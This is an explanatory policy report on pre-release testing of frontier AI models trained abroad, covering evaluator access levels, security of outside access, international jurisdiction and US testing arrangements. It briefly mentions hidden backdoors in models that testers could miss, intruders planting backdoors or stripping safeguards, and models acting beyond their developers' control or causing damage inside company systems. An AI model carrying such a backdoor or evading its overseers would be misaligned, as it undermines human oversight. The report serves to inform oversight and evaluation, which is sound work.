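# Who can test a frontier AI model before release when it is trained in another country

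## What is tested before release, and why might the place of training matter?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and training one usually takes very large amounts of computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies that train such models, using data centres, which are large buildings full of specialised chips. During a training run, which takes weeks or months, the chips adjust an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. The working model consists of these weights and the architecture, which is the design that fixes how the numbers combine. Anyone who holds a file containing the weights can copy it like any other file.

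Before release, the developer's staff and sometimes outsiders run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could give serious help with harms such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, or act beyond its developers' control. Some governments also have their own testers. When a company trains, tests and sells a model in one country, it is fairly clear whose rules apply. If the company trains the model in a data centre on another continent, several governments may have some claim to test it, but not a firm one.

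### From the training run to the release

Training starts with its longest and most expensive stage, in which the model learns from a vast body of text and other data. During this stage the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at intermediate points. In shorter rounds of training that follow, the model learns to carry out instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests. The developer then adds safeguards around the model, such as filters that screen questions and answers. Employees may already be using the model by this time, while customers get access last. A developer's use of a model inside its own company is called internal deployment, and it often happens before or without any release.

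Testers could step in at any of these points. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a 2024 essay by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute), proposes a first round of tests when a model overtakes the previous best on general benchmarks, which can happen in the middle of training. More tests would follow a major update, such as connecting the model to a new tool, or when outside researchers discover a way to draw new abilities out of an old model. The institute presents this as more sophisticated than its practice at the time, which centred on testing shortly before release and monitoring afterwards. Permission for an outsider to test a model shortly before release is called pre-deployment access.

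By the time an outsider gets pre-deployment access, the weights exist and the company's staff may have used the model for a good while. A test just before release is early enough to catch risks from customer misuse, but it may come too late to prevent theft of the weights or damage by the model inside the company's own systems.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes four main testing techniques. Automated question sets are quick to run and cover many topics. Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal, such as finding a piece of text hidden in a target computer system (a "capture the flag" exercise). In red teaming, experts try to get dangerous help out of the model. Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only, say, a search engine. AISI sorted these tests into tiers, starting with quick automated ones and adding slower ones where the first results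 looked worrying. The lightest tier takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting, and the heaviest can take several weeks. AISI considered the science too young to certify a model as safe, even after the heaviest tests.

### What an outside tester needs

At a minimum, testers need a way to send the model questions and read its answers. An API, a controlled connection through which one computer sends requests to another, lets them do this from anywhere in the world. Specialists call this black-box access because testers see only what goes into the model and what comes out.

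The version that customers get is poorly suited to testing for dangerous capabilities. If it declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester cannot tell whether it is unable to answer or was trained to refuse. Testers therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, with the filters turned off. They also want to read the model's written reasoning, which can show whether a bad answer reflects a real limit in its abilities.

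Grey-box access lets a tester see some of a model's internals, such as the log-probabilities used to select its next fragment of text. Suppose a model would give a short, dangerous, correct answer once in a thousand attempts. A tester who asks a hundred times will miss it about nine times in ten (0.999 to the power of 100 is roughly 0.90), but could calculate the one-in-a-thousand chance directly from the log-probabilities. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the tester chooses. This gives a better idea of what a determined misuser could get the model to do. White-box access gives the tester full access, including to the model's internal states as it computes.

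*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three access levels that combine these degrees with the information and time a tester also needs.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, written reasoning, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, filters on or off | Outline of training topics, standing instructions to the model, statements about internal test results, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
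| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, the filters' responses | Also tool and data configurations, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also internal states, fine-tuning towards an objective of the tester's own, full access to the filters | Also a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, rules on staff access | More than 20 business days |

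The 20 days come from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which asks developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. The three levels are one interpretation of it, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that others are possible.

In practice, outside testers have often had far less access than even the lowest level calls for. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluation group, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no developer that gave outsiders more than 20 business days, and no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model (one whose weights the developer does not release). They argue that testers with three weeks or less can usually run only the tests they already have, because they lack the time to design new ones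 for the model or fix those that fail. Developers can fairly reply that a model may change a good deal in four weeks, so the results of a long test may not describe the version that is released.

Time and depth of access do not substitute for each other very well. A tester who has only four days can make little use of deep access. A tester who has a month and a full set of documents, but cannot examine the model's internal states, may still miss a backdoor (a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour) that would show up in those states.

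Security is developers' main reason for limiting outside testers' access. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate the risks of each kind of access, drawing on three workshops in late 2025 and 39 experts in all. Querying the model is among the least risky, though a rival could still collect enough answers to train an imitation. Letting testers read the weights carries a high risk of theft, and letting them change the weights is the most dangerous because an intruder could remove the safeguards or plant a backdoor. Their remedies include login details that expire automatically, secure enclaves (protected hardware in which a tester can work with the weights but not take a copy) and computing environments that block any export of data.

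The ratings are expert judgements, which the report calls indicative. Google supported the report financially and has an obvious stake in how much outsiders get to see. More important here, Hurel and colleagues cover only private evaluators and independent researchers, not government regulators, who may have powers to demand access that no contract gives them.

### What distance changes

None of these needs ties the tester to the place where the model was trained. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit connection can carry in under half an hour. An American company could finish a run in Abu Dhabi, copy the weights to Virginia the same day and let a team in London test the model remotely. Charnock and colleagues point out that even white-box work can go through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. If a developer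 insists that testers visit a secure room, the room can be wherever the developer chooses to keep a copy.

The place of training hardly matters for the testing itself, with some exceptions. A contract or a local law might forbid moving the weights, and a security-minded developer may want as few copies as possible. Testing a copy can show what the model does, but not how much computing power was used to train it or whether other models were trained in the same building. Those records are held by the developer and the cloud operator, which is the company that runs the data centre or rents out its computing power.

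Location matters for law, custody and leverage. In this report, the home state is the country where the developer is incorporated or has its headquarters. The host state is the country that contains the data centre used for training. A market state is a country, or the European Union, where the model is offered to users. If OpenAI trained a model in Abu Dhabi and sold it in Germany, the United States would be the home state, the United Arab Emirates the host state, and the EU a market state. The cloud operator could come from a fourth jurisdiction.

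*The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, sets out the issues from the American side. A data centre abroad operates under local law, and the host government may be able to compel a company to disclose data or alter its operations. The government could use such a power to test a model, or to stop others from testing it, even if the power was not written for that purpose.

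Whoever physically holds the machines has custody of them. Few evaluators need access to the computing infrastructure, and Hurel and colleagues describe this kind of access as the hardest to detect and revoke. A host state and a local cloud operator are near that infrastructure from the first day of the training run, months before any tester has a login. Encryption and guarded premises can keep them from reading the weights, but the developer has to rely on those defences throughout the run.

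A host country has leverage over a developer that depends on a large cluster of chips there, because moving the cluster is slow and expensive. Brookings's main concern is that a host could use this leverage to put pressure on American policy during a diplomatic crisis. A host could also use it to get an early look at a model, though that would depend heavily on the terms of the particular agreement. The paper leaves the question of how likely any of this is to later instalments. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, funds the series.

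### How much frontier training takes place abroad

Epoch AI's *Data centers*, a survey based on satellite images, permits and other records, covered 99 large sites in November 2026. The same five sites rank highest in both power and computing capacity, and all five are in the United States. The largest by power, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, draws 1,246 megawatts. About 1,000 megawatts, or one gigawatt, could supply a city the size of San Diego. The survey does not cover every site, and it does list large ones abroad, including two in the Malaysian state of Johor. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, puts the American share of the worldwide buildout at almost three-quarters as of May 2025.

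The best-known project abroad is a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced it in May 2025, with a first phase of one gigawatt, and called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* named that first phase Stargate UAE and promised 200 megawatts in 2026. By December 2025, the target for the 200 megawatts was the third quarter of 2026, according to the head of the Emirati state investor Mubadala in The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025).

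On 18 November 2026, after the third quarter had ended, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed working capacity at zero, with 200 megawatts due in December and the full gigawatt in January 2028. Epoch's newest satellite image of the site was a year old, so the entry is partly a forecast. On 8 December, Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported that the first two buildings, meant for 200 megawatts, were complete. A complete building still needs chips installed and running before it is a working cluster. At most, buildings were complete for 200 of the announced 5,000 megawatts. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, part of the same Stargate programme, was running at about 600 megawatts in April, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), and at 824 by November.

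It is also unclear how much training the Abu Dhabi site will do. Data centres mainly train models and serve them, which means answering users' requests (also called inference). Serving benefits from being near users, because distance adds delay, whereas training can happen almost anywhere with enough power and chips. Training is therefore technically easier to send abroad, yet the public case for Stargate UAE has mostly been about serving. OpenAI speaks of providing computing capacity within a 2,000-mile radius that includes up to half the world's population. Larry Ellison, the chairman of its partner Oracle, has talked of connecting every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. The same chips can often do both jobs, so a data centre's size shows what it could train but not how it is used. Epoch AI does not try to separate training sites from serving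 sites.

Saudi Arabia's plans are as large, but its working capacity is harder to establish. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports that Humain, a company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, intends to build more than six gigawatts of data centre capacity and says it is on schedule. Humain was also seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, which suggests that much of the plan has yet to be carried out. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) adds that by July 2026 Humain had received at least some advanced Nvidia chips, and Saudi officials had begun to emphasise applications over training new models. It also mentions a data centre in Paris with money from the Abu Dhabi investor MGX and the French developer Mistral as its anchor. If Mistral trains models there, it will be training in its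 home country, even with foreign investment in the site.

For companies deciding whether to build data centres abroad, speed matters more than cheap electricity or tax breaks, according to the Carnegie Endowment report. It estimates that a one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, so a company should be willing to pay double the American price for power to open a year sooner. The United States builds quickly by international standards, but Brookings points to slow grid connections in some areas and local moratoriums on new data centres. Gulf states offer energy, permissive siting rules and ample capital.

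The Gulf's advantage in speed was never large. According to Just Security, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE took an average of about 22 months before the war with Iran, compared with two years in the United States. The war has probably erased that advantage. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the structures and cut power, and the fire-suppression systems caused water damage. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target, and in July missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again. If the war adds six months to construction and moderately raises building and insurance costs, the return on a data centre in the UAE falls below the return on one in the United States.

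The UAE's response to Iranian attacks may mean that training there no longer has a single host site. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on accounts from six people familiar with the matter, describes a plan to split the rest of the campus into a network of centres around the country, some of them underground. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned. Any developer that trains within range of such attacks has good reason to keep copies of its checkpoints elsewhere, which would further loosen the tie between a model and its place of training.

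There is no public evidence that any leading American lab has trained a flagship model mainly abroad. Companies seldom publish where they train their models, so the lack of evidence alone would prove little, but capacity figures also suggest that none has. The largest known clusters are American, and in early December 2026 the flagship Gulf site, in Abu Dhabi, had only its first two buildings complete, enough for 200 of the planned 5,000 megawatts. The location of training could change quite soon. Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 megawatts would hold about a sixth of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, which is enough for a substantial training run. The full gigawatt, if it arrives in 2028, would exceed Colossus 2's current capacity.

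## Which governments can claim authority over a training run abroad?

When a company trains a model abroad, several governments can usually claim authority over the run, because international law lets states regulate much conduct outside their borders. A state needs a "genuine connection" to what it regulates. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality*, that connection can be territory, effects within the territory, the nationality of the person or company, or a threat to the state's security. Two other grounds, harm to a state's nationals and universal crimes such as piracy, are barely relevant to testing before release.

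No general rule ranks competing claims, so the home state, the host state and a market state can all have lawful authority over the same run, and the developer may have to satisfy each. The American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of the law, once held that states must weigh their own interests against those of other states. It dropped this requirement from its latest summary of foreign relations law because it found too little support for it in what states do. Some international lawyers have criticised the change.

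### Making a rule and enforcing it

Lawyers distinguish the authority to make a rule from the authority to enforce it. A state can often make rules about conduct abroad but can rarely enforce them there.

The classic case began when a French ship, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas. Turkish nationals died, and Turkey prosecuted a French officer once his ship reached Istanbul. France objected, but in 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled for Turkey. It held that a state may not use its power on another state's territory without permission, but may use it at home in cases about acts abroad. In a 2006 survey, the United Nations Secretariat treated this judgment as the starting point for the modern rules.

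On that reasoning, the United States could order a Californian company to test a model it had trained in Abu Dhabi, and fine the company in California if it refused. It could not send inspectors into the Abu Dhabi data centre without Emirati consent, since investigating counts as enforcement. Hacking into the servers to examine the model would also be legally risky. The UN survey mentions an American investigation that searched data in Russia, on the ground that the data would otherwise have been lost, and notes that lawyers usually regard such searches as violations of sovereignty. A tester who logs in with the developer's permission avoids this problem.

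States that consider a foreign rule excessive can also obstruct it. In 1996 the United States passed the Helms-Burton Act, which sought to penalise foreign companies for doing business with Cuba. Canada, Mexico and the EU responded with blocking statutes, laws that can forbid companies to comply with another state's rule. A host state could likewise forbid a cloud operator to give its records to a foreign regulator. Courts in some countries will not make a company obey a rule if obeying it would break the law of the place where the company has to act. A blocking statute in the Gulf could therefore weaken a foreign order even in the courts of the state that issued it.

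### What each ground reaches

The host state has the most obvious claim, because it has authority over the building, the machines, the people who work there and any copy of the weights on its territory. A copy sent elsewhere comes under the law of the place where it arrives. A state can also claim territorial authority over conduct that takes place only partly inside its borders, if an essential part happens there. If engineers in London direct a training run in Abu Dhabi, Britain could argue that part of the run takes place in Britain.

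A sale in Germany takes place on EU territory, which is enough for the EU to regulate it. A government can also set conditions on how models sold in its market were trained. The European Parliament has proposed such a condition for copyright, which would bar models from the EU market if their training, wherever it took place, did not comply with EU copyright rules. The proposal has no legal force, as *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) points out, and it may conflict with world trade rules.

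A state where a model would be sold has a harder time claiming authority over it before release. The effects ground covers foreign conduct that has a substantial effect inside the regulating state, and governments use it mostly against cartels and other restraints on competition. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog, American competition law applies to conduct abroad if the people behind it intended a substantial effect in the United States and caused one. An unreleased model on a server in Abu Dhabi would probably fail that test because it has not yet had any effect. Merger control is a closer precedent for testing before release. The EU reviews mergers between foreign companies before they go through because of what they might do to competition in Europe. A government could argue that foreseeable harm from a model justifies a similar check, but this would stretch existing practice,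 and developers would surely contest it.

Nationality lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. The US ban on bribing foreign officials, for example, covers any business organised under American law or with its principal place of business in the United States. A testing law with the same scope would cover an American developer training in Abu Dhabi. Nationality also gives the United States a claim over an American cloud operator there and over American engineers on its staff.

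A government's claim to authority over its own companies is weaker when it extends to their foreign subsidiaries. In 1982 the Reagan administration barred American-owned companies abroad from selling certain oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982) called the rules "sweeping extensions of US jurisdiction which are unlawful under international law". Reagan lifted the controls that November after talks with the allies. Voetelink (2023), in *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law*, notes that international law still does not generally allow a state to treat a foreign company as its own national on the basis of ownership. If an American developer trained a model through an Emirati subsidiary, the US government would be safest directing its orders to the parent company.

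US export law treats some foreign-made goods as subject to American control because manufacturers used American technology to make them. Voetelink argues that national security is a better justification for this control than the nationality of the goods, because an object such as a chip cannot have a nationality in international law.

The security ground covers conduct by foreigners abroad that is directed against a state's security or a few other basic interests. Standard examples include espionage, counterfeiting and the murder of government officials (American Law Institute summary, reproduced in H2O's *Protective Principle*). Training a general-purpose model is very different because it is not directed against anyone, even if the result could help someone mount a cyberattack. Voetelink calls it "a big step" to use this ground against China's development of AI, though he thinks it conceivable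 given what is at stake. States can also easily abuse the ground, because each defines its own security interests. A government with evidence of a specific threat from a specific model would have a much stronger case than one that wanted to test every foreign model as a precaution.

Even if a government has a good claim to authority under international law, it must pass a law to exercise that authority. The photo agency Getty Images faced this problem when it sued Stability AI in London over the training of an image generator. Stability is a British company, as TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) notes, so Britain could have regulated its conduct abroad on the basis of nationality. But Stability had trained the model in Amazon data centres in the United States and, according to Carpmaels & Ransford's *Getty v Stability AI*, Getty conceded that no employees had worked on the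 training from Britain. Getty then dropped its claim about the training. It lost its remaining copyright claim in November 2025 and has appealed.

American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. If Congress wants a testing law to cover training runs abroad, it should say so in the text.

### Cloud operators as a foothold abroad

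A government may have authority over the company that runs a data center abroad, even if it has none over the site itself. This is the main argument for focusing on cloud operators. The operator knows who rents the chips, how many and for how long, and it can cut a customer off. If the operator is American, the US government can send an order to its headquarters, which can then instruct staff at the site. Some researchers have proposed also using operators to check whether developers keep their promises.

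In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of the world's computing power a government could reach in this way. During the second and third quarters of 2024, they searched for data centre projects in 193 countries, leaving out the United States. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each country and used ordinary searches where it returned nothing clear. They reviewed every entry by hand rather than relying on the tool's summaries. They listed 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with a recorded investment of $360 billion.

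Richardson and colleagues counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it, but not if it supplied only money or hardware. They started from a list of well-known providers, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Huawei and Alibaba, and checked what each did in each project.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
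|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, including sites in China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

The figures are rounded, and an "AI project" is one with reported AI uses. American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these made up almost half of the total value. Among projects with a known operator, American companies' share of the investment was about three-quarters. A government that pays for a data centre at home to escape foreign control may therefore still end up with an American operator.

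Richardson and colleagues add the American and Chinese shares together and conclude that foreign companies operate about 53% of the investment. But the Chinese share includes data centres inside China, where those companies are not foreign. The tables in an earlier version, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), put Chinese operators outside China at 1%, so the foreign share is closer to 49%.

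They also estimate that the United States could claim authority over about 76% of the world's computing capacity. They take an outside estimate that 54% of capacity is on American soil and add 48% of the rest, the American operators' share (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76). The result is very rough because the 54% comes from a survey of hyperscale data centres, the very large sites of the big cloud companies, whereas the 48% is a share of investment in a mixed sample of projects. Investment is also an imperfect measure of computing power, since construction costs vary between countries and big buyers get discounts.

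The sample also lacks an identified operator for more than half of the projects, perhaps because many were still at the planning stage. Some of those operators may be American, which would make the 48% too low. China publishes little about its own data centres, so the sample may be missing some of them, which would make the 48% too high. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the announcements of May 2025 that led to the large Gulf projects. The study is decent evidence that American companies run a large part of the computing power outside the United States, but very weak evidence of who will run the sites where a frontier model might be trained abroad.

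Each of those sites may have more than one operator. The Abu Dhabi campus involves the Emirati company G42, OpenAI and Oracle. One company can run the building and its power supply while another rents out the computing. The company renting out the computing is more useful to a regulator, because the one running the building may know how much electricity a training run uses but little about the model. Brookings expects the security risks of a site abroad to depend partly on whether an American or a foreign cloud company operates it.

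An operator's nationality gives its home government some pressure to apply at home and a good opening for talks with the host country, but not control of the site. The United States and China both have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad. But a power to obtain records is not a right to test a model, and an operator may be unable to read weights that the developer has encrypted. If the operator works through a local subsidiary, the old dispute about ownership and nationality arises again. The host state can also order the people at the site not to cooperate. Richardson and colleagues themselves expect that governments would have to negotiate such claims with the host countries.

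### One training run, four governments

An American company might train a model on American-made chips in a Gulf data centre run by a local firm. The company might also copy the weights to Virginia, employ researchers in London and plan to sell the model in the EU.

While training is under way, the host state has the strongest claim to authority because the building is on its territory and the operator is its national. If its law allows, it can demand the operator's records or send officials to the site. The United States can give orders to the developer, which is an American company, but it cannot claim authority over the operator based on nationality. To get the operator's records, it would need the host's cooperation or a condition it had attached to the export of the chips. If an American cloud company ran the site, the United States could seek the records through the company's headquarters.

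Once the weights are in Virginia, the United States can claim authority based on territory as well as nationality, and its courts can reach the model. The host state keeps its authority over any copy still in the Gulf. If the developer deletes that copy, the host can still ask about the training run but no longer has a model to test.

Britain's claim is based on the researchers' presence in London. It can regulate their work there and require them to answer questions, whatever their nationality. Its claim would be much stronger if they also kept a copy of the weights there. If they only log in to a server in Virginia, an order to let British testers use the same connection could be challenged, because it would affect a machine abroad that belongs to an American company.

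The EU has the weakest claim during training. Its claim becomes strong when the company offers the model to European customers, and a company that wants those customers has reason to cooperate earlier. If the company decides not to sell in Europe, the EU loses most of its leverage, even though a criminal elsewhere could still use the model to attack a European hospital. The EU could then claim authority based on the model's effects in Europe or on security, but to enforce its rule it would need the company to have a presence or assets there, such as offices or bank accounts.

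| Government | What it can claim | What it can enforce alone | Where it needs help |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The developer and its American staff (nationality); the copy in Virginia (territory) | Orders and penalties against the developer; access to the copy in Virginia | Entry to the Gulf site; the local operator's records |
| Gulf host state | The building, machines, staff and local copy (territory); the operator (nationality) | Inspections, demands for records, a halt to the work | Access to the copy in Virginia; answers from company staff abroad |
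| United Kingdom | Work done in London (territory); British staff anywhere (nationality) | Questions to staff in London; access to anything stored there | Access to weights held abroad |
| European Union | Sale of the model in Europe (territory); serious effects there (effects) | Conditions on sale; penalties against assets in Europe | Access before release, if the company does not plan to sell there |

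The table shows what international law would allow. None of these governments necessarily has a domestic law that uses all of this authority.

Governments' claims can also conflict. The host state might order the local operator to hand over a copy of the weights for testing while the US government ordered the developer to prevent it. Both orders could have a recognised legal basis, and international law has no rule that would settle which takes priority. The outcome would then depend largely on practical matters, such as whether the operator could get past the encryption and how badly the developer needed to keep using the site.

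### When a lab has two home states

Google DeepMind would be hard to classify as solely American. Its founders set it up as a British company in London, where it still has its headquarters. Google, an American company, bought it in 2014 and merged it with the Google Brain research group in 2023. The lab has many staff on both sides of the Atlantic, and Google sells its models.

If the lab trained a model in the Gulf, Britain could claim authority over the British company and the work in London, and the United States could claim authority over Google. An American claim directly over the British company would rest on ownership, which European governments rejected as a ground in 1982. In practice, Washington could order Google to make its subsidiary comply. Britain might try to use the subsidiary to claim authority over Google. The UN survey describes something similar in European competition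 law, where the EU has used a broader theory of nationality to establish authority over multinationals with local subsidiaries.

A lot would depend on which company counts as the developer. The London lab may employ the people who designed the training run, while Google pays for the chips, holds the weights and decides when to release the model. A testing law could settle this by putting the duty on whoever controls the weights, and Google DeepMind's home state would then probably be the United States. If the duty fell on whoever carried out the training, the home state could be Britain, or both countries.

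## What can the United States require of an American lab that trains abroad?

In early December 2026, no American law required a developer to let the federal government test a model before release. Federal testers work under agreements that a company can leave. California has a safety law for frontier developers, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Both rely on publishing and reporting, and neither gives state officials access to a model. Training abroad does not exempt an American company from any of these arrangements, because they apply to the company or to the model's release. The government also has a separate power, export controls, which it used against Anthropic in June 2026.

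| Instrument | What it provides for | Is government testing compulsory? | Does the place of training matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with the Commerce Department's testing centre (since 2024) | Federal tests before and after release | No | Apparently not |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Classified tests of hacking ability before release | No | No |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Company promises on safety teams, controls and outside auditors | No | No |
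| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Published safety plans and reports | No, but large developers must follow their own plans | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | No, with the same qualification | No, if the model has another link to New York |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023 to January 2025) | Reports to the government on training and on the company's own tests | No | No |

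### The Commerce Department's testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) handles most federal testing before release. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and, as CIO Dive reported, assigned it to develop voluntary standards and make agreements with AI companies. By November 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to match "super intelligence," the administration's preferred term for AI.

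No statute establishes CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the leading labs has a legal duty to listen to it. Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed its director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

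Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). That is about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets (Associated Press via ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) puts the budget at $15 million and considers even that too little for systematic testing. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill to put CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that figure insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount.

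CAISI gets access to unreleased models by agreement. It announced the first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) concluded that every major American lab was now taking part, though Meta was not on the list.

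NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part. CAISI's access may well be good, but NIST did not publish how long each test lasted or how many changed a release, so the figure of 40 is hard to interpret.

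Companies have their own reasons to cooperate. SecureWorld notes that they help define what counts as safe AI, and that public concern about AI threats creates demand for the security products some of them sell. A lab that wants federal contracts also has an interest in staying on good terms with Washington. A company that expects its model to pass has more incentive to cooperate than one with a worrying model and a rival about to release.

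CAISI used to publish some of its findings. On 9 June 2026 Amrith Ramkumar, citing unnamed sources, reported in the Wall Street Journal's *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the article, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the officials included the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and CAISI was expected to keep testing internally. Later that month the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross asking him to let CAISI publish as far as possible.

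The pause was only partial at first. A letter from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) cites a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published in July. By November, the Associated Press was reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, also said that officials had asked CAISI to report informally to a White House office.

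NIST's description of the agreements contains no condition about where a company trains. CAISI has evaluated Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, so foreign training does not prevent testing. But DeepSeek published its weights, which let anyone test them. For an unreleased American model, CAISI depends on the developer's consent, whether the weights are in Texas or Abu Dhabi. An agreement also avoids the problem of Google DeepMind's two home countries. Because the lab has agreed to American testing, nobody has to settle which government could have ordered it.

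### The order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. A draft from May would have given the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models, but Trump postponed it hours before the White House was due to announce the signing, as CyberScoop reported. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cut the period to at most 30 days and made the whole process voluntary. It works as follows:

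1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests that measures a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. They also set the score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets that threshold. The director of the NSA decides, in consultation with CISA, the National Cyber Director and others.
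3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose the partners together, so that defenders can find and fix weaknesses before the model becomes widely available.

The 30 days therefore come before the first release outside the company, which may be well before the public release. That is better than testing in the final week. But 30 days is the maximum, and a developer could offer only three. A model that the company uses only internally has no release date to count back from.

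The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. If the NSA director finds a model to be extremely capable at hacking, the developer can still release it the next day without violating the order. The finding's only legal effect on the developer is to open a cooperative process. It also concerns only cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

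The order does not mention where a model is trained. It applies to "AI models" and "developers", so a company could submit a model trained in Abu Dhabi in the same way as one trained in Ohio. The order also gives the government no new authority over data centres abroad. If the NSA director decides that a model is dangerous while a copy of the weights is still in the Gulf, the order provides no way to have that copy moved or deleted.

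The administration finished the detailed framework by the August deadline but did not publish it. The official cited in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* gave no details of its contents. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) confirms that the government was inviting labs to take part and could not compel them. Because the threshold and the tests are both secret, a developer can only ask or guess whether its model is covered.

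There are doubts about who will do the testing. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, notes that CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials under Trump. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the scheme could also fall short if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems would create a target for spies.

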